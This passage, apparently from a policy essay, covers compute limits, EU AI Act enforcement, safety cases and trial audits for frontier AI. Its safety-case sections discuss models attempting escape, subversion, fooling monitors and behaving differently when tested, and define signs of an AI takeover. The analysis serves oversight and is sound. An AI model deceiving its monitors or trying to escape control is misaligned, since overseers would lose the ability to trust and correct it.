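Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is another possible route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, so nobody knows whether courts would accept one that slowed production. A specific exemption from Congress would be safer, especially if it covered only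 named safety limits and barred companies from discussing prices.

### What the European Commission can do

Europe has clearer powers over models than the United States, but they apply mainly to models on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, and seek access to the model and its source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

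The Commission can also update the law's compute thresholds by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This is faster than passing a new law, and much faster than the joint resolution that the US Senate's frontier AI bill would require.

The AI Act covers models that companies place on the European market. An American company could train a model in Texas and use it only for its own research, and the Commission would have little power to stop it. The act also has no general limit on research compute and no waiting period. Europe could pressure a company by blocking its products, but many Europeans who use those products safely would lose them.

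### Where should a limit sit?

Even with better instruments, officials would have to decide how strict to be, and that depends partly on how much AI progress relies on compute. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to some power. If the power is 1, cutting research compute by 90% leaves progress at 10% of its former pace. If the power is 0.5, the pace falls to 32%, and if it is 0.2, only to 63%. The same cut could therefore be close to a pause or a fairly mild slowdown.

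The evidence on how much compute matters is incomplete. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI assistance. Limiting compute might still slow progress, because the AI assistants run on chips too. The Indian Express reports that METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Experiments that gave teams different amounts of compute would help, and a company could run some without slowing its whole programme.

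Officials would also need to know whether risk rises smoothly with capability or jumps at some unknown point. Nobody can settle this from a handful of frontier models, especially because safeguards change along with capabilities. Researchers could at least repeat the same tests of deception, sabotage and control on each generation of models to see whether failures are gradually becoming more serious.

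A safety case is supposed to bring such evidence together. Its author states a claim, such as that a model cannot escape from a company's computers, then breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with tests or reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo have chosen four claims for Apollo's work: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

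Estimating the overall risk is much harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to escape, a 5% chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 10% chance that the outer barriers then fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance of escape. But if any model clever enough to fool the monitors could also get through the barriers, the chance is 0.5%, ten times higher. The result depends heavily on whether the safeguards can fail together, which can't be learned by testing each one separately.

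Testing cannot easily show that a risk is very low. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1% per trial, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure. For a chance below one in a million, the tester needs about three million, and even those are weak evidence if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument about safety-critical software in 1993.

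Regulators would have to define an event before estimating its probability. For an irreversible AI takeover, the AI Futures Project considers late signs, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, and early ones, such as a chief executive who cannot switch off the company's own data centre. An early sign would leave a government time to respond, but experts might disagree about whether the takeover was irreversible. The group would set separate probability ceilings for different levels of harm, up to extinction.

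A bad safety case can be worse than none if it reassures people without good reason. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Regulators could guard against this by paying a second team to look for the strongest reasons to reject each case. Until risk estimates become more reliable, a safety case is better suited to exposing weak arguments than to showing that a risk is 0.8% rather than 1.2%.

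### Trial runs

The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to test all of its proposals before they need them. It gives priority to a trial in which companies set aside 5% to 20% of their compute for safety research and publish the results. The trial would produce some useful research immediately and show how much companies need to keep secret.

A company that joined alone would pay for research that its competitors could use, so the trial would be fairer if all the leading companies took part. At 5%, officials could record how often companies asked to withhold details, whether outside researchers used the published work, and how much it helped rivals build more capable models. If outsiders found the work useless, moving to 20% would waste four times as much computing.

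A cheaper trial would test the checks without imposing any limit. Two audit teams could separately classify the same company's work for a month and compare results. If they disagreed about jobs using 4% of its compute, that would hardly affect a rule that allowed 50% for research. But it would make a 5% limit almost unenforceable, because one team might count 5%, which complies, and the other 9%, which doesn't.

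The group also suggests choosing auditors and negotiating their access in advance, before the need is urgent. Companies could start giving them figures on compute use, reports of safety incidents, and details of any training that might make a model appear safer without making it so. The White House accord requires companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors could run the first such exercise if the companies let them examine chip use as well as internal controls.
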